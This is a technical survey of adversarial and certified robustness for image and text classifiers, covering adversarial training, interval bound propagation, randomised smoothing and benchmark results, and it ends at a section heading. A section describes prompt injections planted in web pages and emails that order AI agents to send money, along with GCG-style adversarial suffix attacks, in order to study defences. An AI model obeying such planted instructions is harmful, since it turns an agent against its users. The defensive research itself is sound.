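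In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ImageNet networks for three epochs on photographs, half of which were entirely covered by a semi-transparent geometric pattern. They did not search for harmful patterns. The networks also withstood patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Random augmentation therefore needs to include the colours an attacker might use as well as the shapes.

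Their results also show that older figures for ordinary networks under random changes are out of date. Across 36 models and six groups of changes, including masks, colour shifts and image corruptions, the average attack success rate ranged from nearly 50% for a ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, to 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Zimmerli and colleagues estimate that the attack success rate is about 12.5 percentage points lower for a model with ten times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. They did not use gradients to search for harmful changes, so large models may still fail against optimised patches and warps.

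## Training text classifiers on adversarial edits

Adversarial training has the same goal for text as for images, but finding adversarial examples usually takes much more computation for text. Ten gradient steps are often enough for an image. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler needed 317 queries per news item, which take roughly as much computation as training on that item 100 times. Researchers have reduced this computation by reusing old attacks, designing faster ones, or perturbing embeddings without searching for real words to substitute. Some have also paid people to look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

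### A fixed set of attacked texts

The simplest method is to attack a trained classifier once, add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and train again. Attacking 100,000 news items with TextFooler would take about 32 million forward passes. Training on the altered texts then takes no more computation than training on any other examples. Meng and colleagues note that earlier projects relied on fixed sets of altered texts because the attacks were too slow to run during training.

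A fixed set of adversarial edits becomes outdated during training because it contains the worst edits for an earlier version of the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives a positive review a score of 1 and labels a review negative if its score is below 0. Changing "great" to "grand" lowers the score by 1.5, and changing "film" to "picture" lowers it by 1.2. The attack stops after the first swap because the label has flipped. Training on the result may stop the first swap from lowering the score, but the second swap, which isn't in the fixed set, still lowers it to −0.2. Training also changes how the classifier responds to other words, so previously harmless swaps may become harmful. The loss on the stored texts can therefore approach zero while a new attack still succeeds.

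### New attacks during training

The remedy is to attack the current classifier again in every epoch or batch, as in image training. This repeats the search many times, so the attack must be fast. Yoo and Qi (2021) designed a fast attack called A2T in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. It ranks words by their gradients in one backward pass, while TextFooler deletes words one at a time and reruns the classifier after each deletion. Training with A2T made BERT and a similar model more robust to A2T and to other word-swap attacks.

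In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) found that drawing random edits at every training step made classifiers more robust than using a fixed set of edits produced by a careful search, and made training about ten times faster. Searching for harmful edits at every step improved robustness further but took more computation.

Meng and colleagues' Geometry Attack is fast enough to run on every batch. They also use it in a first training stage, before the classifier has seen any labels. The attack looks for word swaps that push the vectors of a text and its altered version apart, while the model learns to keep those two vectors similar and to give other texts different ones. Adding this stage to adversarial training made the classifier more robust than adversarial training alone, and the stage can use large collections of unlabelled text.

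A trigger phrase that causes errors on many texts takes less computation to regenerate than separate edits to each text, because one search covers the whole collection. Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for new trigger phrases after each round of training and added them to reviews in the next round. Accuracy on attacked reviews rose from 12% to 48%, still far below the roughly 90% for reviews without added words.

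### Training on perturbed embeddings

Embedding-space methods avoid the search for real words, but FreeLB with K gradient steps still takes about K times as much computation as ordinary training. ASCC, the synonym-mixing method of Dong and colleagues, also needs several gradient steps per batch, and its training loss resembles that of TRADES.

ASCC also changes how the embeddings themselves learn. If the search represents word i by a mixture of options v_ij with weights w_ij, the gradient with respect to the embedding parameters φ is

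$$\nabla_\phi \hat v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\nabla_\phi v_{ij}$$

Each update therefore adjusts the vectors of all the synonyms in the mixture, in proportion to their weights. When the perturbation is instead a free vector added to the original word's embedding, as in Miyato and colleagues' method, the update adjusts only that word's vector.

Dong and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an LSTM, an older network that reads text word by word. Its accuracy was 79.0% against the genetic attack and 77.1% against PWWS. Training with perturbations in an L2 ball gave 20.1% and 11.7%, and the undefended network scored 1% or less. In another test, removing the entropy penalty, which favours real words over mixtures, lowered accuracy against PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%. Even with only ordinary training, an LSTM that started from the embeddings reached 73.4% robust accuracy, compared with 7.9% for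 an undefended one.

### Failures found by people

People can find failures that involve more than swapping synonyms, and they can check whether the label is still correct. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. A tool showed them which words most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

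Training on the failures roughly doubled the time the contractors needed to find another one, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not hurt performance on ordinary text. But even with the tool, collecting 1,000 failures at 13 minutes each would take about 217 hours, and the contractors could still fool the final classifier.

### Eleven defences under the same attacks

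Until 2021, most papers on defences used their own attacks and limits, so their results were hard to compare. Li and colleagues trained BERT with 11 defences and ran the same three attacks on each: TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps. They used 1,000 test texts from each of two collections. The table gives the average accuracy under the three attacks, sorted by accuracy on the news texts.

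| Defence | Method | News, clean | News, attacked | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | embedding steps with no limit on length | 95.1% | 49.7% | 93.2% | 42.7% |
| RanMASK | hides random words, averages over copies | 91.7% | 44.1% | 92.3% | 25.3% |
| Fixed set | attacked texts made in advance | 94.4% | 41.6% | 91.9% | 14.2% |
| MixADA | fixed set plus blends of clean and attacked texts | 94.3% | 37.7% | 91.9% | 12.7% |
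| SAFER | random synonyms, averages over copies | 94.3% | 37.4% | 91.5% | 39.3% |
| InfoBERT | embedding steps plus extra penalties | 95.1% | 36.8% | 92.0% | 14.4% |
| TA-VAT | embedding steps adjusted for each token | 94.8% | 36.7% | 93.0% | 23.4% |
| FreeLB | embedding steps within a small ball | 94.7% | 36.1% | 93.0% | 24.7% |
| DNE | mixtures of synonyms, averages over copies | 93.9% | 33.1% | 90.4% | 27.2% |
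| ASCC | mixtures of synonyms | 92.3% | 32.6% | 87.8% | 14.8% |
| PGD | embedding steps within a small ball | 94.7% | 30.3% | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| None | ordinary training | 94.5% | 23.3% | 92.1% | 7.1% |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, drops the projection that keeps the perturbation inside a small ball. After t steps of length α, the perturbation can be no longer than tα, so the number of steps limits its size. Li and colleagues used 30 steps for news and 10 for film reviews. In a separate test on news, increasing FreeLB's limit on perturbation size from 0.01 to 1 raised accuracy against TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%, and removing the limit had no further effect. This fits the earlier point that a small ball leaves out many real synonym swaps.

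FreeLB++ did not win every comparison. On news, RanMASK scored 49.5% against BERT-Attack and FreeLB++ only 41.8%, slightly less than plain FreeLB.

ASCC did far worse here than in Dong and colleagues' tests, partly because Li and colleagues gave attackers synonym lists based on counter-fitted embeddings and defenders lists based on GloVe. When the defenders could use the attackers' lists, accuracy against TextFooler on news rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. A real attacker is unlikely to share a list, so the lower figures are more realistic.

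The way a defence combines its predictions can also distort the results. SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonym substitutions. Against TextFooler on news, the same underlying classifier scored 31.8% when SAFER averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted their votes. Li and colleagues explain that a single swap hardly changes the vote count, so a greedy search cannot identify which swaps help. An attack designed for voting might remove much of the advantage.

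Overfitting to one attack makes gains uneven across attacks. On film reviews, training on a fixed set raised accuracy by 8.7 points against TextFooler and 10.8 against TextBugger, but by only 1.6 against BERT-Attack, which chooses words by context. On news, the gains were large against all three attacks. Testing with only TextFooler or TextBugger would have missed the weakness on film reviews, so at least one test attack should draw its edits from a different source than the training attack.

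### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less in these experiments than it usually does for images, where the average loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points. On news, nine of the 11 defences lowered accuracy by less than one point, and FreeLB++ raised it by 0.6. The largest loss on either collection was 4.3 points, for ASCC on film reviews. Miyato and colleagues proposed embedding perturbations to improve ordinary accuracy, so it makes sense that small perturbations do little harm.

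The comparison makes text classifiers look better than they should, though, because they also gained less robustness. FreeLB++ still lost about half its accuracy under attack, while the best CIFAR-10 networks lose about a fifth. When Li and colleagues increased FreeLB's limit from 0.1 to 1, accuracy against TextFooler rose from 36.1% to 45.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.9%.

### Models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

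All these classifiers use BERT or smaller networks, so they provide little evidence about how robustness changes with model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label, then trained it on 20,000 examples of a task.

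The six tasks for Pythia were detecting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 was used on only the first four. All models exceeded 85% clean accuracy except on the two conversation tasks, where none reached 75%.

The attacks add tokens to the end of the text:

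- RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until the label flips or the attempts run out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens, but improves them with the gradient-guided search described earlier. It shortlists 256 replacements for each position and tests 128 single replacements per iteration.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens with a beam search of width 7 and needs no gradients.

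In the password and word-length tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second item, so the suffix cannot change the correct label. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in the task of comparing word lengths.

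### Rounds of 1,000 examples

Howe and colleagues' adversarial training avoids a stale set by adding to it in every round:

1. Attack 200 clean training examples, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Build a set of 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. Up to 800 come from the pool, and from the fourth round on, recent examples and those with a high loss are more likely to be chosen.
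3. Train on this set, save the model and start again.

They also made the attack stronger as training went on, from 8 to 64 iterations for GCG, because an attack of fixed strength would hardly ever have succeeded in later rounds. The attack's search takes most of the computation. With 128 tests per iteration, attacking 200 examples takes about 200,000 forward passes at 8 iterations and 1.6 million at 64, while training on 1,000 examples takes the equivalent of about 3,000 forward passes.

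On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size. The training also helped against GCG with 128 iterations, twice the highest number used in training. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would have to reach the target in a hundredth of the rounds to use the same computation. The actual reduction in rounds was much smaller. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead during training but did not extend it.

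### Attack compute against training compute

More computation helps the attacker in a predictable way. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on each text, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. With a = 0.5, for example, four times as much computation doubles the odds of success, so a success rate of 2% becomes 3.9%. A low success rate against a short attack is therefore no guarantee against a longer one.

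Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attack success rate rises if both sides keep doubling their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger, and if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it.

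The result is about growth rates and does not mean that attacks already take less compute than defense. The defender trains once, but GCG has to search again for every text. For Pythia on spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the original pretraining compute cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to below 10%. That attack used about a tenth of the adversarial training compute on a single email. An attacker who needs thousands of successful emails would use far more compute than the defender, unless one suffix worked on many of them.

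The forecast for larger models is also uncertain because it extends a trend beyond the sizes tested and relies mainly on GCG. A more efficient attack would favour the attacker. A faster search during training would favour the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that searching in a model's internal representations instead of among real tokens could provide one.

### Other suffixes and other positions

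Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random suffixes gave much less protection against optimised ones. It cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small Pythia models and helped larger models even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that seeing any strange suffix teaches small models something simple that large models have already learned.

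Moving the added tokens showed that the models had overfit to suffix attacks. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while the robustness of small Pythia models improved slowly or levelled off. When the tokens were at the start, no model was reliably protected. The models had evidently learned something about the end of the text as well as about adversarial tokens in general. The test with tokens at the start used only one training run per model because it takes much more computation. But a spammer can choose where to put the extra words, so training should vary their position.

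### Hate speech, rumours and extremist posts

People who post harmful content can misspell words, swap them or rewrite whole sentences. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defences against all of these in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. They used 998 comments labelled for hate speech, 6,425 tweets labelled for rumours and 10,319 posts from an extremist forum. The table shows attack success rates on the rumours, averaged over 20 runs.

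| Defence | Character edits | Synonym swaps | Rewording by a language model | Edits at several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| One-step training on embeddings | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Average over rewordings, BERT | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Average over rewordings, five detectors | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

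Adversarial training alone helped only moderately, and one-step training on embeddings hardly helped at all. Chai and colleagues' method gained much more by averaging the detector's predictions for each new post and N rewrites of it, which a language model produces without changing the meaning. Averaging reduces the influence of any one misleading version.

They support this with a bound. Let the predictions have variance σ², and let their mean lie on the correct side of the decision threshold at a distance δ. The probability of a correct answer is then at least

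$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

With σ = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and nine rewrites, the bound is 77.5%. It assumes that errors on different rewrites are uncorrelated. If the detector misreads the topic, it will probably be wrong about every rewrite, and adding more won't help. Rewriting may also make the scores noisier for the attacker, so part of the gain could come from a less effective search, as with voting.

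The full system combines five detectors with a small network that weights their predictions. Chai and colleagues use clean and attacked posts to train the detectors and the weighting network in turn, with separate sets of posts for the detectors and the network. Otherwise the network would learn its weights from predictions on posts the detectors had already been trained on, and would overestimate how reliable the detectors are.

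To check for overfitting, they trained this system on the first three attacks in the table and tested it on all four. Accuracy on attacked rumours was 85.6% for the known attacks and 82.9% for the new one. Without adversarial training it was 81.7% and 79.3%, so the training added 3.9 and 3.6 points. The gain was almost as large on the new attack, perhaps because the training attacks already covered characters, words and sentences.

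### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

An AI agent that reads web pages or emails for a user may come across instructions planted by an attacker, such as an order to send money. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a classifier that removes such instructions before the agent reads them. The paper directly compares training on perturbed features with training on real paraphrases.

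A fixed language model φ first turns text into vectors. For a user request q, a document s and a sentence s_j in it, the classifier receives two vectors joined together:

$$x_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j),\;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s \text{ without } s_j)\,\big]$$

The first vector describes the sentence alone, and the second measures how much the sentence changes the text as a whole. "Send the payment" may be normal in reply to a request to pay a bill but suspicious in a restaurant review. Training updates only a small network that classifies these vectors.

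Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial examples. For feature-space training, they moved each malicious sentence's vector with a single FGSM step from a random start, computing a new step for every batch. They limited the change in each half of the vector to 25% of the average size of the values in that half. For paraphrase training, a language model rewrote each malicious instruction up to 21 times, in seven styles. They generated the paraphrases once and reused them throughout training. This is less of a problem than reusing texts produced by attacking the classifier, because the paraphrases were never chosen to fool an earlier version of it.

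The training loss weights adversarial examples by α and clean examples by 1 − α. In the tests, another language model rewrote each instruction over six rounds, using feedback from its attempts on the protected agent. The results below are for AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. "Tasks" is the share the agent completed without an attack, and "attacks" is the share in which the attacker got what they wanted.

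| α | Features: tasks | Features: attacks | Paraphrases: tasks | Paraphrases: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Without any detector, the agent completed 65.8% of the tasks and 52.5% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the protection therefore came from the classifier itself, before any adversarial training. The two training methods gave nearly the same results up to α = 0.01, even though the perturbed vectors may not correspond to any real sentence. At higher values of α, training on paraphrases stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

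This loss is much larger than the clean-accuracy losses in Li and colleagues' benchmark. One reason is that a single mistake can remove a sentence the agent needs. If the classifier wrongly removes 1% of harmless sentences, a document with 50 of them has about a 60% chance of staying intact.

Adversarial training reduced task completion even more on AgentDyn, which has longer and more complex tasks. At α = 0.05, the agent completed only 7.0% of the tasks after feature-space training and 3.3% after paraphrase training, compared with 36.7% at α = 0. The 36.7% may be partly luck. It comes from the middle setting for how readily the classifier removes sentences, so one would expect it to fall between the results for the other two settings. Without adversarial training, those were 18.3% when the classifier removed sentences more readily and 23.3% when it removed them less readily.

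The best α also depends on the type of task. In banking tasks, adversarial training made attacks much less successful and barely affected the agent's ability to complete legitimate tasks. In GitHub tasks, it prevented few attacks and stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing α separately for each application, using a validation set that resembles the agent's real work.

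## Training on a bound that covers every allowed change

Adversarial training uses whatever damaging change its search happens to find. The loss at that change is a lower bound on the worst loss, because a better search might find something more harmful. Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that gives an upper bound U:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{found}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; U(\theta, x, y)$$

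If the calculation shows that the correct label keeps the highest score throughout the perturbation set, no attack within that set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with such a proof. An input without a proof may still be safe, so true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Interval bound propagation

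Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside the network with a range. Suppose a text has two words and the network represents each by a single number. Across all allowed synonyms, the first word's number lies in [0.2, 0.5] and the second's in [−0.1, 0.4], so their sum z lies in [0.1, 0.9]. If the score is z − 0.05 and a positive score gives the correct label, the score is at least 0.05 and the text is certified. The work grows with the number of words, not the number of combinations. A text of 20 words with nine options each has 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions, but IBP needs only 20 ranges.

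Later layers follow similar rules. If the inputs to a weighted sum have midpoints mᵢ and half-widths rᵢ, the output range is

$$\sum_i w_i m_i + b \;\pm\; \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i$$

The program applies a ReLU to both ends of a range, and the product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. At the last layer, the program takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for each wrong one. U is the loss for these scores, and training can minimise it by gradient descent.

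The bound can be very loose, because IBP treats ranges as independent even when they come from the same number. For example, a network that computes its score as z − (z − 0.2) always outputs 0.2, which is positive. But if IBP gives z the range [0.1, 0.9], it gives z − 0.2 the range [−0.1, 0.7], and subtracting the second range from the first gives [−0.6, 1.0]. That range includes negative scores, so IBP can't certify the network even though it is safe.

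Looseness can also build up when a network processes text word by word. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give the example of a network with two state values that rotates its state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15% at each step. The box around a rotated box is larger than the original, so the interval bounds grow by 20% per step even with the shrinking. After 50 steps, the actual uncertainty is about 0.03% of its initial size, but the box IBP puts around it has grown 9,000-fold.

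Training on U makes the network avoid computations that IBP bounds loosely, so IBP can certify many inputs for that network but almost none for a network trained normally. Methods that give tighter bounds than IBP for a fixed network have consistently worked less well as training objectives. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites one explanation, that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

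### Film reviews in which every word may change

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used IBP to train the first text classifiers with proofs of robustness to every combination of word swaps from a list. Each word in an IMDB film review could change to any of up to eight neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and all the words could change at once. At test time, a language model also ruled out swaps that made the text much less likely. The median review still had 10³¹ allowed versions.

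They tried three small networks: one that averages word vectors, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The comparison method, data augmentation, added four randomly altered copies of each training review. Each cell gives accuracy under Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, then certified accuracy, both measured on 1,000 reviews.

| Training | Word average | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6% / 0.8% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 6.9% / 0.0% |
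| Data augmentation | 34.6% / 3.5% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| IBP | 70.5% / 68.9% | 75.0% / 74.2% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

For the CNN trained with IBP, the true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so the attack and the bound are each within 0.8 percentage points of it. The 0.3% bound for data augmentation is much less informative, because IBP may be too loose for that network. Jia and colleagues did not compare IBP with adversarial training, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow.

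The CNN's clean accuracy fell from 89% with normal training to 81% with IBP. The IBP-trained model reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making it wider or deeper didn't help. IBP training took two to four times as long as normal training. Checking 1,000 reviews with IBP took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

Fixed word vectors gave at most 52.2% certified accuracy, because the box around a word's synonyms contained too much else. The successful version passed each vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, so the network could learn vectors with tight boxes. Training also started with boxes of zero size and gradually enlarged them. Starting with full-size boxes lowered certified accuracy by five points.

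A simpler defence would give all synonyms the same vector, so that swapping them could not affect the network. But chains of synonyms connected 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, so all of these words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", would have shared one vector.

Xie and Alanwar (November 2026) report results at about the same level for longer texts. They put a neutral passage before each review and let it repeat any number of times, with synonym swaps allowed in every copy. A small recurrent network trained with IBP had 83.7% clean accuracy and was certified on 72.2% of the reviews for every number of repeats. However, the network has a short memory and retained no detectable trace of a review once 4,096 neutral words had followed it. Normally trained networks of the same kind were not certified on any reviews, although they kept up to about 50% accuracy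 under attack.

### How random noise can give a guarantee

Randomised smoothing certifies a different kind of classifier, which runs an ordinary base classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. An attack succeeds only if it changes which label is most common.

Noise training changes only the classifier's weights. The classifier still makes one prediction per input, so an attacker can search for a rare point where that prediction is wrong. Smoothing takes a vote over the predictions for many random copies of the input, so a rare misclassified point has little effect on the result. To change the result, the attacker must move the input far enough that a large share of its copies are misclassified. The copies of two nearby inputs come from overlapping distributions, which limits how much the vote can shift between them, whatever the base classifier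 does.

For images, the usual noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the leading label wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up wins p_B, no change with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is 0.23. Ford and colleagues' formula puts the nearest error at the same distance if the boundary is flat. Moving the image by 0.23 then takes it to the boundary, where half of the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. If the boundary is curved, the base classifier may have errors much closer to the image, but the guarantee for the vote still holds.

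Voting takes a lot of computation, usually several thousand predictions per input (Prach and Lampert, 2024, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*). The true shares p_A and p_B are also unknown, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen statistical confidence. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 99.993%, which limits R to 3.8σ. Certifying larger changes takes stronger noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

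Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to the usual L∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 1.74. With noise of σ = 0.5, half the full brightness range, the winning class would need more than 99.97% of the votes to guarantee that no change of that length alters the prediction.

Adding noise during training does not by itself guarantee robustness, even when the aim is to bound the network's sensitivity. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalise a network when its output changes too much between a training image and a noisy copy. Their best MNIST classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20. However, they call this robustness "empirical rather than certified" because random noise can miss the direction in which the network is most sensitive.

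### Random edits to text

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) apply smoothing to synonym swaps. Their program replaces every word with a random word from that word's set, classifies the result and repeats. If the sets for a word and its synonym overlap by a share q, swapping the two can shift any label's vote share by at most 1 − q. For several swaps, the limit is 1 minus the product of the overlaps. With three swaps and overlaps of 95%, vote shares can shift by at most 14.3 percentage points. The leading label can lose at most that much and the runner-up can gain at most that much, so the swaps can't change the prediction if the lead is more than 28.5 points.

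With 200 swaps at 95% overlap, the limit would be almost 100 points and the guarantee would be worthless. SAFER can nevertheless allow every word to change, because of how it builds the sets. It follows chains of synonyms, and if a chain contains no more than 100 words, they all share exactly the same set. Swapping them then has no effect on the vote. In longer chains, each word's set contains only its 100 nearest words, so the overlaps are partial. Set size has a large effect on results for a CNN on IMDB:

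| Largest set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Jia and colleagues' IBP method certified 79.7% with the same type of network and the same synonym lists. SAFER's main advantage is that it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works with BERT, where it certified 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, both methods did much worse with a CNN, at 24.9% for SAFER and 14.0% for IBP.

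SAFER trains its base classifier on random synonym swaps, much as Jia and colleagues did for data augmentation. Their augmented CNN had 35% accuracy under attack. Adding a vote to similar training gives SAFER over 80% certified accuracy, although the synonym lists were not identical.

Text-CRS, by Zhang and colleagues, extended smoothing to other word-level edits, with a different kind of randomness for each. The table shows certified accuracy for BERT at the lowest noise level on IMDB, where an ordinary BERT had 91.5% clean accuracy. The last column gives average certified accuracy across three collections on texts that had fooled undefended models.

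| Edit | Random change to each copy | IMDB | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | swaps, with closer synonyms more likely | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Reordering | shuffled words | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Insertion | shuffled words and Gaussian noise on the embeddings | 90.8% | 77.1% and 79.3% (two attacks) |
| Deletion | shuffled words, some of them removed | 91.4% | 77.1% |

Zhang and colleagues state no minimum size of change for these figures, which appear to show almost no drawback. Certified accuracy falls as the size of the change grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

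### Proofs against typos

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies robustness to a limited edit distance by taking the classifier's votes on many copies of the text, each with random parts deleted. If an attacker substitutes r tokens and each token is deleted with probability p, all the substituted tokens are deleted with probability pʳ, leaving a copy that the original text could also have produced. The attack can therefore change a class's expected share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ, which is about 27 percentage points for p = 0.9 and three substitutions.

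Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, bound how much one character edit can change the classifier's scores, which avoids random sampling. If the correct label leads by 2.4 and each edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits cannot change the label. Their method, LipsLev, scales every layer during training to keep the limit per edit at or below 1. A single forward pass then certifies how many edits cannot change the label.

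When only one edit was allowed, they could also test every possible text, up to 85,686 for one news article in the AG-News collection. This shows exactly how far each bound is from the true result. For each collection, the table shows results for one of the three networks they trained.

| Collection | Clean | One edit, all texts tested | One edit, IBP | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, LipsLev |
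|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

For one edit, the exhaustive test is the better choice if up to about 20 minutes per text is acceptable, because it is exact and this version of IBP takes even longer. LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second or less per text and is the only one of the three that can handle two edits, but on AG-News and IMDB it fails to certify most of the texts that survive attack.

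The limit on sensitivity also lowers clean accuracy. On short film reviews, the same small network reached 86% to 89% without the limit and 63% to 67% with it. LipsLev does not cover transformers such as BERT, partly because one changed character can alter how the text splits into tokens.

### Certified and measured robustness on images

The best image methods now train on a weighted sum of the two bounds, the loss on attacked images and the IBP loss. After training, a slower verifier searches for proofs of robustness, splitting hard cases into smaller ones. The mixed loss is not an upper bound, but the proofs are still valid because they come from the verifier.

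AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' version, uses an adversarially trained teacher network to supply the target probabilities for the attacked images. The table compares AD-CERT with plain IBP training on networks of the same type. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Test, L∞ budget | IBP: clean | IBP: certified | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
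| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% | 19.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Years of work have raised certified accuracy at 8/255 by about half a percentage point. SortNet, a specialised design, reaches 40.4%, far below the 75% that the best adversarially trained networks achieve under attack.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that some of this progress came from uneven tuning. They gave each method the same number of trials and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy each achieved. At 8/255, plain IBP was among the best methods for users who want higher clean accuracy, but newer methods were clearly better at 2/255. Researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, results were worse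 in every case, so published figures are probably too high.

Running the verifier also takes a long time. For one method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, checking the selected networks took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the comparison.

Networks with limited sensitivity can be certified without a verifier. Prach and Lampert certify an image if the correct label's score leads every other score by more than √2 times the L2 budget. They certified 61.7% of images for one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 36/255, which allows much less change than 8/255 on every value. The same architecture trained with a different loss function reached 93.2% clean accuracy, but its certificates were not competitive. Each doubling of the training data added about five points of certified accuracy. Their networks could also fit the training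 images robustly, so the shortage of data seems to matter more than the network's design.

### When a bound is worth its cost

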